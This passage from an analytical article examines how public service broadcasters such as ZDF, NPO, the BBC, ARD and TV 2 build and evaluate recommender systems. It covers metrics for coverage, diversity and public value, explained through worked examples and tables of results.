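ZDF first used bandits for a row called "Newly available…", which combined new programmes with ones that editors wanted to promote. Editors had previously filled the row by hand. A bandit suits this row because new programmes have no viewing history for collaborative filtering to use. According to Grün, ZDF wanted to automate the row, evaluate bandits as recommenders, and improve the public service metrics through exploration. ZDF compared the bandit's selection with the editors' on coverage and topic diversity, and compared clicks in an A/B test.

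The second use was the personalised stage, the large area at the top of the start page. ZDF wanted diversity there for new users and serendipity for known users, while balancing automatic recommendations with editors' choices. ZDF does not know new users' tastes, so it cannot yet tell what would surprise them, but a varied page shows them what is available and helps the system learn what they like. With somebody like Maya, who has watched crime drama for months, it can aim for something outside her usual range.

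For the stage, ZDF used a contextual bandit that took account of the user's segment, a group of people with something in common. The simplest version of such a system keeps a separate table like the one above for each segment, so the opera could do badly with crime viewers and well with concertgoers. Grün also listed segments among the ways to save electricity, and he asked how individual personalisation needs to be and how little data it could use.

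Exploration does not guarantee what ZDF wanted from it. The bandit gives credit to programmes it has little data on, but these may be entirely predictable to the viewer. A second new crime series would enter Maya's table with no displays and the same starting score as the opera. By ZDF's own definition it would not be serendipitous for her, because crime is her best-known area of interest. Exploration should raise coverage fairly reliably, since the bandit tries every new programme. It raises diversity and serendipity only if the untested programmes happen to differ from the familiar ones, or if the engineers add a rule to ensure that they do.

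Grün recognised part of this when he told his audience that diversity requires diverse content and that ZDF needs metadata to make diversity "actionable". A bandit can only choose from what editors have commissioned, and engineers can't measure differences that nobody has recorded. If ZDF's descriptions don't record that one water film follows customers and the other defends the companies, an algorithm that uses those descriptions can't balance them.

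### The results in 2023

According to Grün, automatic recommendations generated half of the viewing that began on the ZDFmediathek's start page, and 60% of smart TV users clicked on personalised recommendations. Each day, 20% of the catalogue was both recommended and used. On the stage, the automated positions showed 150 different programmes a day and got many clicks for positions of their kind.

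The 20% figure is the strongest evidence that ZDF served more than the most popular programmes. Unlike the usual coverage formula, it includes only programmes that people also used. It is a daily figure, and a monthly one would presumably be higher. But Grün didn't say what the figure was before the recommender, or how large a share the editors reached by hand, so it doesn't show how much the change of method contributed.

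The figure of 150 programmes is weaker evidence. Grün reported it under the heading of diversity, but it is a count across all users, so it is closer to a measure of coverage and we can infer little from it about any one person's page. If the automated positions had a million displays a day, the count would be 150 whether ZDF showed each programme about 6,700 times or showed one hit 985,100 times and the other 149 programmes 100 times each. No serendipity figure was reported for this stage either, although serendipity was its aim for known users.

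At the time, ZDF was aiming for "mostly complete automation and personalization" of the service in compliance with its remit. That makes the quality of the metrics more important, because fewer editors would be there to notice what the metrics miss.

### What got no number

Grün named impartiality as one of ZDF's values, but none of the four metrics measures impartiality, balance or diversity of opinion. The diversity metric could in principle compare viewpoints, but ZDF described it as comparing topics, and ten programmes on ten topics can all take the government's side.

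Checking each programme for impartiality doesn't ensure that a viewer's recommendations are balanced. If ZDF's recommender shows someone a film about customers but never the one about managers, no editor has made a mistake, and no metric would register anything unusual. ZDF could still reasonably reply that impartiality doesn't belong in an algorithm, since editors check each programme before it goes online and boards supervise the whole. *Rechtliche Vorgaben für die Gestaltung von Software öffentlich-rechtlicher Medienplattformen* (Rhein, Dreyer and Schulz, 2021) examines how legal remits might be mapped into structures, procedures and code, and a broadcaster may well decide that the first two are enough for impartiality.

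Clicks probably remained the bandit's reward as well. Grün didn't state the reward explicitly, but he reported clicks as the outcome for both uses and listed "additional KPIs" (key performance indicators) among the next steps for the stage. The method doesn't require clicks to be the reward. If ZDF counted each click on the documentary as 1.5 clicks, the documentary would score 11.3% in round 3 and stay ahead of the football, even if only six in a hundred crime viewers clicked on it. Somebody would then have to justify the number 1.5 and explain why it applied to this film and not to *Celebrity homes*.

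ZDF also used clicks to measure quality when it tried to save energy. Its engineers tested a small language model against the existing system for choosing the next video, to see if they could save power "without sacrificing quality". The click rates were almost the same, with a split of 50.88% to 49.12%, and the small model needed an estimated 99% less power for training and 93% less for producing recommendations. The engineers reported no diversity or coverage for either model, so the test does not show whether one offered a narrower choice.

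Grün's general reply to such criticism was "One remit, many metrics", meaning that different places in the service need different algorithms and metrics, and there is no "one and only public service media algorithm". This is sensible engineering. Somebody who has just finished the third episode of a series wants the fourth, and ZDF handles that with a simple rule and no diversity metric. The approach is less satisfactory as a way of accounting for the remit, because the treaty applies to ZDF's output as a whole, and every row can meet its own aims while part of the remit is assigned to none of them.

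One fairly simple check would have been to use the law's own categories. de Zoeten, Hauck and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Entertain You*, did this with 2022 data from one of Germany's largest public service video platforms, which they didn't name, so the results can't be attributed to ZDF. They put each programme into a category from the remit, leaving out advice because it made up less than 1% of the recommendations and clicks:

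| Share of | Education | Information | Culture | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos available | 24% | 42% | 16% | 18% |
| Viewing time available | 27% | 22% | 20% | 31% |
| Editors' recommendations | 16% | 6% | 8% | 69% |
| Personalised recommendations | 43% | 3% | 6% | 47% |
| Clicks from users' own searches | 9% | 6% | 18% | 66% |

The editors' selection contained a much larger share of entertainment than the algorithm's, and the researchers suggest testing a larger share of algorithmic recommendations. This counts against the idea that editors protect the remit while algorithms pursue the audience. But the algorithm mostly replaced entertainment with education, and it recommended even less information and culture than the editors did. Across the legal categories as a whole, the two selections were about equally far from the catalogue. Using the RADio formula from the previous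 section without rank weighting, the distance from the mix of available videos is 0.49 for the editors and 0.48 for the algorithm, and the distance from the mix by viewing time is 0.34 for both.

The catalogue is a debatable reference because it contains many short news clips that are out of date within a week. De Zoeten and colleagues also had to reconstruct the editors' choices from archived web pages for 11 of the 15 days, and to assign each programme to a single category, although a satirical show can both inform and entertain. Another possible reference is the schedule of ZDF's main television channel, which was 33% information and 54% entertainment in 2022. Against either reference, a start page with 3% information would be hard to reconcile with a remit whose full breadth is supposed to be visible there. The same page could still score well on coverage, novelty, diversity and serendipity.

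### Since 2023

ZDF has continued to work with bandits. In March 2025 its employee Charlotte Kiltz gave a presentation, *Contextual multi-armed bandits*, at a European Broadcasting Union event where the Norwegian and Flemish broadcasters NRK and VRT also discussed the method. ZDF has another system for quantifying values, the ZDF-Kompass. Riemann's *A Compass to Navigate the Audience* examines how the broadcaster developed and introduced it, amid concern that the growing use of audience data in journalism will let popularity crowd out quality.

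ZDF may soon share its recommender with other broadcasters. The amended treaty requires ARD, ZDF and the national radio broadcaster Deutschlandradio to set up a joint company for a shared technical platform, which should include recommenders that use little personal data. The broadcasters call their joint project Streaming OS. The digital policy association D64 welcomed the cooperation in *Stellungnahme ZDF Drei Stufen Test* (2026), its statement on ZDF's plans for its online services, but found some of the plans too timid. If the three share a recommender, they will have to agree on what its metrics mean, or at least on which ones each of them can switch on.

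The treaty now also requires ARD, ZDF and Deutschlandradio to develop some of the missing metrics, so that reviews of their output are comparable. The criteria include the output's effect on public debate and on how users form opinions, as well as the balance and diversity of its topics and opinions. A council of six independent experts will report every two years. The reviews cover the broadcasters' output and its main parts, so they could still miss a recommender's lists. But if ZDF finds a workable measure of balance for its programmes, its engineers will have much less reason to leave balance out of the recommender.

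## Who can judge how much public value a programme has?

ZDF's engineers could count topics because someone had recorded a topic for each programme. But a person has to watch a film to judge whether it gives a fair account of, say, the water companies. The Dutch broadcaster NPO asks its viewers for such judgements, and Swedish Radio asks the journalists who make the stories. At the BBC, editors review the recommender's choices before they reach the public.

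### Ratings from Dutch viewers

Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, describe how NPO uses a mobile app to poll thousands of people a day about the public value of programmes they have watched. NPO turns the answers into a public value score and uses it as a weight in its recommender.

Harbers, Willemsen and Rutten (2020) describe an earlier version in more detail in *Values in Public Service Media Recommenders*. They attended design meetings, interviewed people inside and outside NPO, and read project documents while the broadcaster was redesigning the recommender for its website, NPO Start. At the time, editors chose most of the site's recommendations by hand, and an algorithm filled a small part of the page for the minority of visitors who had accounts. The algorithm weighted five factors: novelty, click-through rate, personalisation, the fraction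 of a programme watched, and public values. The public values factor came from users' ratings of programmes on eight values, including pluriformity, the Dutch term for a variety of views and backgrounds.

In outline, the score takes three steps:

1. People who have watched a programme rate it on each value.
2. NPO combines the ratings into one number for the programme.
3. The recommender multiplies that number and the other factors by their weights, and adds up the results.

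In the second step, a high mark on one value can make up for a low mark on another. If NPO takes a plain average, a well-made but one-sided film that gets 9 out of 10 on seven values and 2 on pluriformity scores 8.1, slightly more than a film with 8 on everything. A minimum mark for each value would prevent this, much as Binst and colleagues suggested for the components of serendipity.

The third step can be tried on Maya's programmes. Suppose the recommender gives equal weight to relevance and to the public value score, divided by 10. (A different weight could change the order, as α did in re-ranking.) Suppose also that only four people have rated the documentary on water companies. If individual marks typically differ from the average by 2 points, the average of four marks has a standard error of 2 / √4, or 1 point, against 0.09 for the average of 500. A careful engineer would therefore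 pull small samples towards the catalogue's average, say 6, by adding 20 imaginary ratings:

adjusted rating = (sum of ratings + 20 × 6) / (number of ratings + 20)

| Programme | Ratings | Average | Adjusted | Relevance | Total with average | Total with adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New crime series | 500 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Football highlights | 500 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
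| Documentary on water companies | 4 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

With the plain average, the documentary takes second place on Maya's page. With the adjusted average, it ranks below football and would need 34 ratings averaging 9 to regain second place. But people can only rate it after watching it, and the app has stopped showing it. A recommender based on viewer surveys therefore needs some exploration, or help from editors, just as a click-based one does.

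### What viewers can't be asked

Pluriformity was the most prominent value in NPO's redesign project, and the team spent much of its meetings discussing what the word meant for a recommender. In the existing algorithm, it was one of eight values inside one of five factors, so with equal weights at both levels it would make up 2.5% of the total. The developers did not know how to translate pluriformity into an implementation and did not think doing so was their job. Their colleagues on the project struggled to define it, partly because they knew little about programming and found it hard to imagine what the developers needed. Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity of What?*, also found widely varying ideas of diversity among practitioners at three Dutch public organisations.

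The survey still gave NPO a number for pluriformity because each viewer could apply their own definition. Most of the NPO Start users whom Harbers and colleagues interviewed had heard of the term only vaguely or not at all. Survey questions therefore have to describe it in other words, such as whether the programme let more than one side speak, and that wording becomes the definition. Viewers also have difficulty noticing which views a programme leaves out. Someone who has seen only the film about the water companies' customers may think it perfectly balanced. Variety of views is also largely a property of a set of programmes, but these viewers rate one at a time.

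The sample leaves out many people, because respondents must watch NPO's programmes, have the app and feel like replying. According to *The Public Method*, an article about a framework for newsrooms that NPO developed with a partner called Sjoege, more than 60% of Dutch adults identify as news avoiders. A survey about news programmes will get few answers from them. NPO could correct for age or region by giving more weight to the answers of under-represented groups, but this cannot supply the opinions of people who didn't watch.

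A recommender most needs to know how people who would not choose a programme themselves would rate it. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 100 would choose a documentary on water companies and rate it 9, while the other 900 would rate it 5 if they saw it. The average for all 1,000 is 5.4, but a survey of the people who chose the film gives 9, and the recommender uses that 9 to decide whether to show it to the other 900.

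The error can also go the other way, because a programme may benefit people who never see it. *The Public Method* gives the example of politicians who behave more ethically because journalists are watching them, a benefit that viewers can't report. Editors using the framework therefore consider what society needs from journalism as well as what individuals need, which is to know, understand, feel and act. *The Public Method* also warns against judging a news bulletin and an investigation by the same standard, since this makes them competitors. A recommender that ranks both by a single public value score creates this problem. The framework is for newsrooms, though, and a recommender that used it would need the editors' conclusions as numbers.

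### Asking people who didn't choose the story

James Meese and Kyle Herbertson, who work at RMIT University in Melbourne, want to fill part of this gap by surveying people whether or not they follow the news. They call the result "civic ground truth", after the machine learning term for labels that a system treats as correct. Their plan has five steps:

1. Collect every article that the commercial site News.com.au publishes in one month, keeping the headline, picture, author's name and date.
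2. Use software to describe each headline by how famous the people and things in it are (from Wikipedia page views), how emotional its wording is, how unusual its combinations of words are, and how much it resembles clickbait.
3. Group similar articles with k-means, the clustering method from the PlaySuisse study, and draw a sample from across the groups.
4. Ask a nationally representative panel to rate these articles for personal interest and for public interest, after a short explanation of what the public interest is.
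5. Train a model to predict the ratings from the features of the articles, and use it to score articles that nobody has rated.

Panel members answer questions that draw on Australian legislation about which news is valuable, and on the RADio metrics. They also answer questions about their own civic attitudes, so the researchers could calculate separate scores for different kinds of citizen. A news service could then use the scores to re-rank its recommendations.

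The fourth step of the Australian method avoids much of the bias in NPO's sample, because respondents rate articles the researchers picked. But the researchers don't collect the text of the articles, so respondents would presumably rate stories they haven't read. NPO's viewers know the programme, but they chose to watch it. It's hard to say which problem is worse. The Australian method seems better for a story whose headline is accurate, and NPO's for a documentary whose value depends on how well it handles the evidence.

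The fifth step is harder to defend. The invented headlines "Minister defends sewage fines" and "Minister defends birthday party" name the same person, have a similar tone and are about equally far from clickbait. A model that used only these features would have to give them similar scores, even if the panel thought one far more important. Most of the features describe what makes a headline attract attention, and Meese and Herbertson acknowledge that their measure of fame tends to favour popular culture. They chose features that software can extract from any headline so that the method would work on future collections of news. A model with access to the full text could distinguish the two stories.

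The method is so far a proposal. When Meese and Herbertson presented it in September 2025, they had nearly finished the questionnaire and the collection of articles but had not run the survey, and they called much of the plan anticipatory. They expected some respondents to rate stories as important to society without wanting to read them, which leaves open what to recommend to those people. Respondents may also give answers they think are respectable, or be influenced by the explanation of the public interest they have just read. The researchers partly welcome that influence because they want people to answer as citizens, but it means the ratings will reflect the researchers' explanation as well as the public's opinion.

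### Labels from the newsroom

A viewer survey comes after people have watched, which is often too late for news. At Swedish Radio, the journalist who makes a story judges its public value, so the judgement can come earlier. Meese and Herbertson describe the broadcaster's "public service algorithm" as a system in which journalists use labels in a story's metadata to signal whether it addresses key public service goals. They do not list the goals or say how much weight a label carries, and they report no results from the system's use.

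In an invented example of such labels, journalists can tick "holds power to account", "reports from outside the big cities" and "explains the background", and each tick adds 0.1 to a story's relevance score. A report from a town beside a polluted river starts at 0.55 and gets two ticks, which raise it to 0.75, above a celebrity story at 0.70. This happens before anybody has heard either story, whereas the documentary with four ratings has to wait for an audience. The reporter also knows things that listeners can't, such as whether anyone from the water company was asked to comment.

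The reporter has an interest in the answer too, because a tick makes the story more prominent. If journalists tick "explains the background" on nine stories out of ten, those nine all rise by 0.1 and stay in the same order relative to one another, so the label's only effect is to penalise the tenth. An editor might check for this overuse by having a second journalist label the same stories, but two people who each tick 90% of stories at random will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. An agreement rate of 85% would therefore be little evidence that the journalists were judging the stories carefully. The newsroom could instead ration the ticks, so that each reporter has to decide which few stories deserve them.

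In 2018, a BBC team building an experimental radio player that relied on editors' labels found that programme makers had applied the subject tags inconsistently. The team filled some of the gaps with software that found the names of people, places and other subjects in the programme descriptions.

### The 2018 radio experiment

*Personalising the Public* (Cowlishaw, Burlington and colleagues, 2018) describes a player that produced a continuous, personal stream of speech programmes. The team wanted it to be diverse, explain its choices, accept corrections and preserve some shared listening. They trained the recommender on six months of listening records from 2017, covering 1% of users of the BBC's online radio service.

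Suppose Maya has finished three programmes: a thriller labelled "crime" and "rivers", a detective play labelled "crime", and a gang documentary labelled "crime" and "cities". Her label counts are 3 for crime, 1 for rivers and 1 for cities. The simplest method scores each new programme by adding up her counts for its labels. A play labelled "crime" scores 3, and a programme about water companies, labelled "rivers" and "business", scores 1.

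This worked much worse than an ordinary recommender because it used no information about other listeners' habits. The team therefore used singular value decomposition, which compresses the table of listeners and labels into a smaller number of underlying patterns and rebuilds the table from them. If people who like programmes about crime and rivers often like ones about business, the rebuilt table gives Maya some interest in business even though she has never heard a business programme. The water programme's score rises, and the player can show her "rivers" as the reason for recommending it. If she removes that topic, the system sets her entry for it to zero and stops using it.

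On past data, the results were mixed:

| Measure | Ordinary recommender | Label-based recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of recommendations that were relevant) | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Recall (share of relevant programmes it recommended) | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Surprisal (novelty in bits) | 2.96 | 9.60 |
| Personalisation | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Cowlishaw and colleagues took the rise in surprisal as a large gain in diversity. Their formula is the same as the novelty formula in the second section, however, so the rise of 6.64 bits means that the recommended programmes had audiences about 100 times smaller (2 to the power of 6.64). A stream of obscure crime plays would score just as well. The personalisation figure counted against one of their aims, since they wanted to preserve shared listening and interpreted the higher score as a more individual service. (The formula they printed measures how much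 two listeners' lists overlap, so they presumably subtracted the result from 1.)

People liked the recommendations better than the accuracy scores would suggest. Fourteen people judged 20 programmes picked for them, and were interested in or had already heard 68% of them. For the 20 most popular programmes, the figure was 39%, but only seven people, all colleagues from the same BBC department, rated those. A popularity list is also a weak baseline for personalised recommendations.

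In lab sessions, seven listeners aged 24 to 32 said they appreciated the variety but were annoyed when similar programmes came one after another. The team concluded that order mattered a great deal in continuous listening, and planned to learn it from the BBC's past schedules. Nobody would have to label anything, because those schedules already contain decades of schedulers' decisions, such as hammocking (placing a less popular programme between two popular ones). But the schedulers made those decisions for a channel with one audience, and a recommender would also learn any habits that had nothing to do with public value, such as giving a slot to whatever filled it last year.

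### Editors as examiners

By 2023, the BBC's recommendations team had found no established set of metrics that captured the BBC's values, so it had nothing to optimise for except engagement. Instead of giving each programme a value, it had editors judge the recommender's output against a standard it had to meet before release. The process went roughly as follows:

1. Data scientists test possible algorithms on past data, mainly for accuracy and coverage. Editors and product managers from the service concerned then help choose one, deciding for example whether higher accuracy is worth lower coverage.
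2. Editors may audit the content, checking how much there is, how broad it is, what labels it has, and which topics are niche or have priority.
3. They compile a list of items likely to cause trouble, including political, legal and distressing stories. The data scientists feed a sample like this into a prototype.
4. Editors score the recommended items in an internal web tool and add comments.
5. The data scientists adjust the algorithm and add business rules, which block some kinds of content and move others up or down. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the scores reach a threshold.
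6. Editors and product managers monitor the recommender's live output, and the BBC releases it to the public only after it has stayed above the threshold for a set number of weeks in a row.

Deliberately choosing difficult items makes good use of editors' time. If one recommendation in 1,000 puts a comedy about drowning next to a report of a drowned child, a random check of 300 recommendations has a 74% chance of missing the problem (0.999^300). An editor who puts the report on the list of difficult items will probably find it in the first session. This method only works for problems that editors can imagine beforehand.

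Requiring a recommender to reach the threshold for several weeks makes it less likely to pass by luck. If a poor recommender has a 30% chance of reaching the threshold in any one week, and the weeks are independent, its chance of doing so four weeks in a row is under 1%. The weeks probably aren't fully independent, because the same weakness will recur whenever the same sort of story is in the news, but a run of good weeks is still better evidence than one.

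A threshold does not make the recommender pursue public value once it has passed. Suppose the team has three versions and requires an average editors' score of 4 out of 5:

| Version | Editors' score | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 5.0% |
| B | 4.7 | 4.8% |
| C | 3.2 | 5.6% |

The editors would rule out C, which is useful because C would get the most clicks. But they would accept both A and B, and an A/B test would then favour A. The BBC's team conceded in 2023 that it still measured the success of its live recommenders by click-through rate, and called this naive. It knew that optimising clicks within one session could mean showing people what they already knew about. It was considering measuring whether people came back instead, though this too would give only a limited picture.

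The BBC's editors also scored recommended items individually, so a page of ten acceptable items could pass even if they all took the same view. In response, the team aimed for diversity across all the rows of a service, some of which editors fill by hand, rather than within each row. That is sensible, but someone then has to look at all the rows together. The team hoped to devote more staff to defining public service metrics, but in 2025 BBC researchers still listed such metrics as missing.

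### Legitimacy, coverage, cost and stability

If a broadcaster publishes 2,000 items a day and its journalists spend half a minute labelling each one, the work takes about 17 hours a day, which is manageable when hundreds of people share it. The archive is harder to label, because a catalogue of 200,000 items, roughly what BBC Sounds had in 2021, would take about 1,670 hours, most of a year's work for one person. If 3,000 viewers a day each rate one programme in a survey, and a usable average needs 30 ratings, the survey can cover at most 100 items a day, or 5% of the output. In practice it will cover fewer, because most of the ratings will go to the same popular programmes.

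An editorial examination takes the same amount of time however large the catalogue is. Reviewing 300 recommendations at a minute each takes five hours per session. But the results describe the recommender and give no value for most programmes, so the broadcaster can't use them to rank programmes. The Australian survey has the widest coverage in principle, since its model can score any article with a headline. If 2,000 people rate 15 articles each, the 30,000 ratings are enough for 1,000 articles at 30 ratings each, and the model has to predict the scores for the rest.

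Viewers and citizens seem to have the strongest claim to decide what is valuable to the public, since they pay for the service. NPO's sample represents its audience better than it represents the country, so the Australian panel has the stronger claim. But an average rating is a doubtful guide to the value of programmes for minorities. If 10% of people rate a programme for Traveller families at 9 and everyone else rates it at 4, it averages 4.5 and ranks low. Meese and Herbertson's separate scores for different kinds of citizen could prevent this, but somebody has to decide which group's score to use on each person's page. The remit also includes duties that a majority might not choose to pay for, and a broadcaster can't drop them because of a survey.

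Editors are fairly legitimate judges because they work under published guidelines and answer to a board, so there is a procedure for complaining about them. They are not infallible, since the editors on the German platform that de Zoeten and colleagues studied recommended mostly entertainment. Journalists who label their own stories know the most about them but have the weakest claim to be the only judge.

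All of these judgements change over time. Ratings of a film about sewage may jump when a beach closes, and Meese and Herbertson accept that public opinion may fluctuate. Their model would also have learned from only one month of news. Editorial teams change too, and a new team may interpret a score of 4 differently. The BBC's staff kept logs of editorial issues and business rules, which helps. They could also re-score a few old recommendations every few months to check whether their standards had changed.

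For a broadcaster that needs a number for ranking, the labels are the most practical starting point, because every new story has them on the first day. The broadcaster could then check the labels against audience ratings. If listeners report understanding the background no better after stories labelled "explains the background" than after other stories, either the label or the question is faulty. A few hundred ratings per label would be enough for this check, whereas scoring each story separately would take thousands.

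### An open iPlayer

Matt Brittin, who became the BBC's director general in May 2026 after a long career at Google, told staff on his second day that the BBC was exploring a "sat nav around bias". According to Broadcast's *New DG tells staff he will build a 'sat nav around bias'*, this technology would analyse the BBC's output for patterns, such as how often certain words or types of contributor appear. Brittin gave no details of how it would work. It could supply some of the missing evidence about balance, but somebody would have to decide which patterns were biased. If ministers spoke twice as often as opposition politicians, that could reflect favouritism or just a week with many government announcements.

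In July, he told a House of Lords committee that the platforms' engineers try to recommend what people will enjoy (Communications and Digital Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He thought their algorithms had in some cases skewed towards sensationalism and argument, but had also rewarded "entertainment, surprise and delight". He expected the platforms to argue that their ranking was the equivalent of the old BBC1 schedule, and that outsiders therefore couldn't interfere with it. Both decide what comes next, but schedulers used hammocking to bring demanding programmes to viewers, and engineers who aim to recommend what people will enjoy have no reason to do the same.

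At the Edinburgh television festival in August, Brittin called for a public service algorithm, alongside opening the BBC to material made by users (Satellifacts, 2026, *BBC : le DG Matt Brittin, ex-Google, propose la création*). By late September he was calling the BBC an "antidote to the algorithm" (Pennington, 2026, *BBC must be an 'antidote to the algorithm'*). The two slogans are consistent if the objection is only to what commercial algorithms optimise, but neither specifies what the BBC's algorithm should optimise instead.

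The plans to open up the catalogue have since become more concrete. In November, Priestley (2026) reported in *BBC 'planning to open iPlayer to ads and other content'* that outside creators might pay to have their work included. On 1 December, Corrigan (2026) reported in *'Start the transition early, set a date that doesn't slip back'* that MPs had questioned Brittin about local creators' access to iPlayer.

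The BBC's examination process depends on a closed catalogue, in which BBC editors have already reviewed every item and only the way the recommender combines them remains to be judged. With outside material, somebody would also have to judge each item. Labels like those used in newsrooms would not help much, because creators would be labelling their own work and would have an even stronger interest in prominence than reporters do. Viewer ratings would arrive only after an item had found an audience.

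Timandra Harkness, a writer and BBC radio presenter, argued in UnHerd (2026) that people who already think the BBC suppresses their views are unlikely to return for user-made content, since someone at the BBC will still have selected and approved it. Having a representative panel of citizens judge the content might persuade a few of them, but it would be slow and expensive for a stream of local videos. The BBC would also still have to decide whether a creator's payment could affect a video's place in the ranking.

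## Do public value metrics conflict with engagement?

When the BBC's editors decide whether higher accuracy is worth lower coverage, they assume that raising one lowers the other. Hauck and colleagues note that people in the field usually think public value metrics conflict with engagement. They tested this on viewers of the ARD Mediathek, the video service of Germany's largest public broadcaster, which reaches about 2.7 million people a day.

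### ARD's live test

The test ran for two weeks in spring 2025 with 109,318 logged-in users, who received 1,429,439 recommendations, or about 13 each. The recommendations appeared in a single list on the front page of the app and in the "My ARD" section. ARD randomly assigned each user to one of five groups. Three groups, with 30% of the traffic each, got personalised lists from different models:

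- ItemKNN, a nearest-neighbour method, finds the ten programmes whose audiences most resemble that of a given programme, and recommends the neighbours of what the user has watched.
- ALS, a form of matrix factorisation, describes every user and every programme by 600 numbers and recommends programmes whose numbers fit the user's.
- Mult-dae, a neural network, learns to reconstruct viewing histories from incomplete copies and recommends what it would expect to find in the user's history.

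The last two groups, with 5% of the traffic each, got lists that were not based on their tastes. One saw random selections from highlights that editors had picked, and the other saw random selections from all programmes available for recommendation. In all five groups, ARD's rules removed programmes the user had already watched, news more than 48 hours old, and every episode of a series except the first.

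Before the live test, the team compared the three models on 90 days of past data. A model scores higher on all four measures below if it includes programmes that users went on to watch, and NDCG and MAP also increase when those programmes are near the top.

| Measure | Mult-dae | ALS | ItemKNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.094 |
| MAP | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| Precision | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.048 |
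| Recall | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.112 |

The neural network came first narrowly on every measure, and the team concluded that it might be a good choice, but live viewers responded differently. In the next table, the playback rate is the average time people watched divided by the programme's length.

| Group | CTR | Playback rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95% | 36.8% | – |
| Editors' list | 1.20% | 32.7% | – |
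| Mult-dae | 3.60% | 44.7% | 3 h 50 min |
| ALS | 3.60% | 45.3% | 47 min |
| ItemKNN | 3.87% | 49.7% | 14 min |

All three personalised models got at least three times as many clicks as the editors' list. The differences in clicks among the three models were not statistically significant, nor was the difference between the editors' list and the random one. ItemKNN's lead in playback rate was statistically significant but was no more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. ItemKNN was also by far the quickest to train, which matters to a broadcaster that retrains its models every other day and wants to save electricity.

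The team then calculated its three public value metrics: coverage, diversity within a list, and popularity bias, measured as the share of recommendations that came from the most popular 2% of programmes.

| Group | Coverage | Popularity bias | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100.0% | 44.5% | 0.71 |
| Editors' list | 3.6% | 98.0% | 0.64 |
| Mult-dae | 74.4% | 84.2% | 0.60 |
| ALS | 70.4% | 80.8% | 0.62 |
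| ItemKNN | 78.6% | 79.4% | 0.59 |

Among the personalised models, ItemKNN had the best engagement, the highest coverage and the lowest popularity bias, but its lists were the least diverse. Hauck and colleagues concluded that coverage and popularity bias did not show the expected trade-off with engagement, and called the combination a "remarkable synergy".

That is a fair description of the choice ARD faced, which was among the three models. But compared with random lists, ItemKNN quadrupled the click-through rate while lowering coverage by 21 points and raising popularity bias by 35. ARD's data therefore does show a trade-off, but it appears when personalised lists are compared with random ones, so a team that compares only good recommenders will hardly notice it.

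### Offline results and live results

The offline test ranked the three models in the reverse order of their live playback rates. Hauck and colleagues don't explain why. One plausible reason is that the past data mostly contain popular programmes, which favours models that recommend them, and Mult-dae did so most. The offline differences were also so small that the test might not have been able to separate the models.

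That excuse isn't available for a test at TV 2, a Norwegian national broadcaster with a commercial streaming service. Klimashevskaia, Alvsvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sequential Recommendations in the Wild*, studied the three suggestions that appear when a film or the last available episode of a series ends. They compared TV 2's usual ALS model with a hybrid that gave most of the weight to what other people had watched next after the same programme. Offline, they scored each model by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the programme the user really watched next is in first place, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third, and 0 if it is missing. The hybrid averaged 0.202 and ALS 0.005, a forty-fold difference. They then ran both models live in May 2024 and collected ten days of data:

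| | ALS | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 1.73% | 1.65% |
| Clicks that led to watching at least half | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Coverage | 10.7% | 9.1% |
| Average popularity score | 0.180 | 0.204 |

ALS got slightly more clicks than the hybrid, and it also had better coverage and less popularity bias, so these public value metrics don't conflict with engagement measured by clicks. TV 2 prefers to measure engagement by viewing time, however, and people who clicked on the hybrid's suggestions watched for longer. Choosing the hybrid for that reason would mean recommending less-watched programmes less.

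Choosing ALS would reduce engagement only slightly, though. Multiplying the first two rows gives 4.2 half-watched programmes per 1,000 suggestions for ALS and 4.4 for the hybrid. With somewhat over 400,000 suggestions from each model, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

Offline tests can also underrate a good model. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* cites a test in 2013 and 2014 on swissinfo.ch, the international news site of the Swiss public broadcaster, in which a new recommender raised the click-through rate by up to 35%, a gain that the offline evaluation had significantly underestimated.

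This is awkward for the many teams that first narrow down their models with offline tests, as the BBC's recommendations team describes doing in *Recommenders with values*. A broadcaster that had chosen among ARD's three models by accuracy alone would have discarded the one that did best with viewers. Keeping a simple model in the live test reduces this risk and takes little extra work, especially if the model trains in 14 minutes.

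### The table as an objective

Of the five options tested, random lists score best on all three public value metrics. If ARD chose an option using only these metrics, it would recommend programmes at random, and viewers would click on about one recommendation in a hundred.

Software optimising only for diversity, coverage and low popularity bias could match or beat the random list on all three without using viewing histories. The random group's popularity score of 44.5% means that a little under half of the recommendable programmes were among the popular 2%. The software could show each of those only once, which would be enough for full coverage, and fill every other place with little-watched programmes as unlike one another as possible. This would bring popularity bias close to zero and make the lists more diverse than random ones. None of the three formulas accounts for what a person likes,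 so Maya, the crime viewer from the earlier examples, could swap lists with a stranger without changing any score.

Nobody at ARD proposed this. Hauck and colleagues presented the metrics next to click-through and playback rates, and they expected random lists to score well by design. The question for anyone who does want a single objective is how much weight engagement needs before the random list stops winning. As a rough test, we can average the three public value metrics (subtracting popularity bias from 1) and express each group's click-through rate as a fraction of the highest:

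| Group | Public value average | Relative CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Editors' list | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Mult-dae | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| ALS | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| ItemKNN | 0.53 | 1.00 |

The random list scores highest when engagement makes up less than about 23% of the total weight, and ItemKNN scores highest above that. The other three never score highest. A plain average also gives more influence to metrics that vary more. Diversity varies by only 0.12 across the groups, while coverage varies by 0.96, so coverage and popularity bias almost entirely determine the result. Rescaling each metric to run from 0 to 1 would make diversity count as much as coverage, and the personalised models would then look worse.

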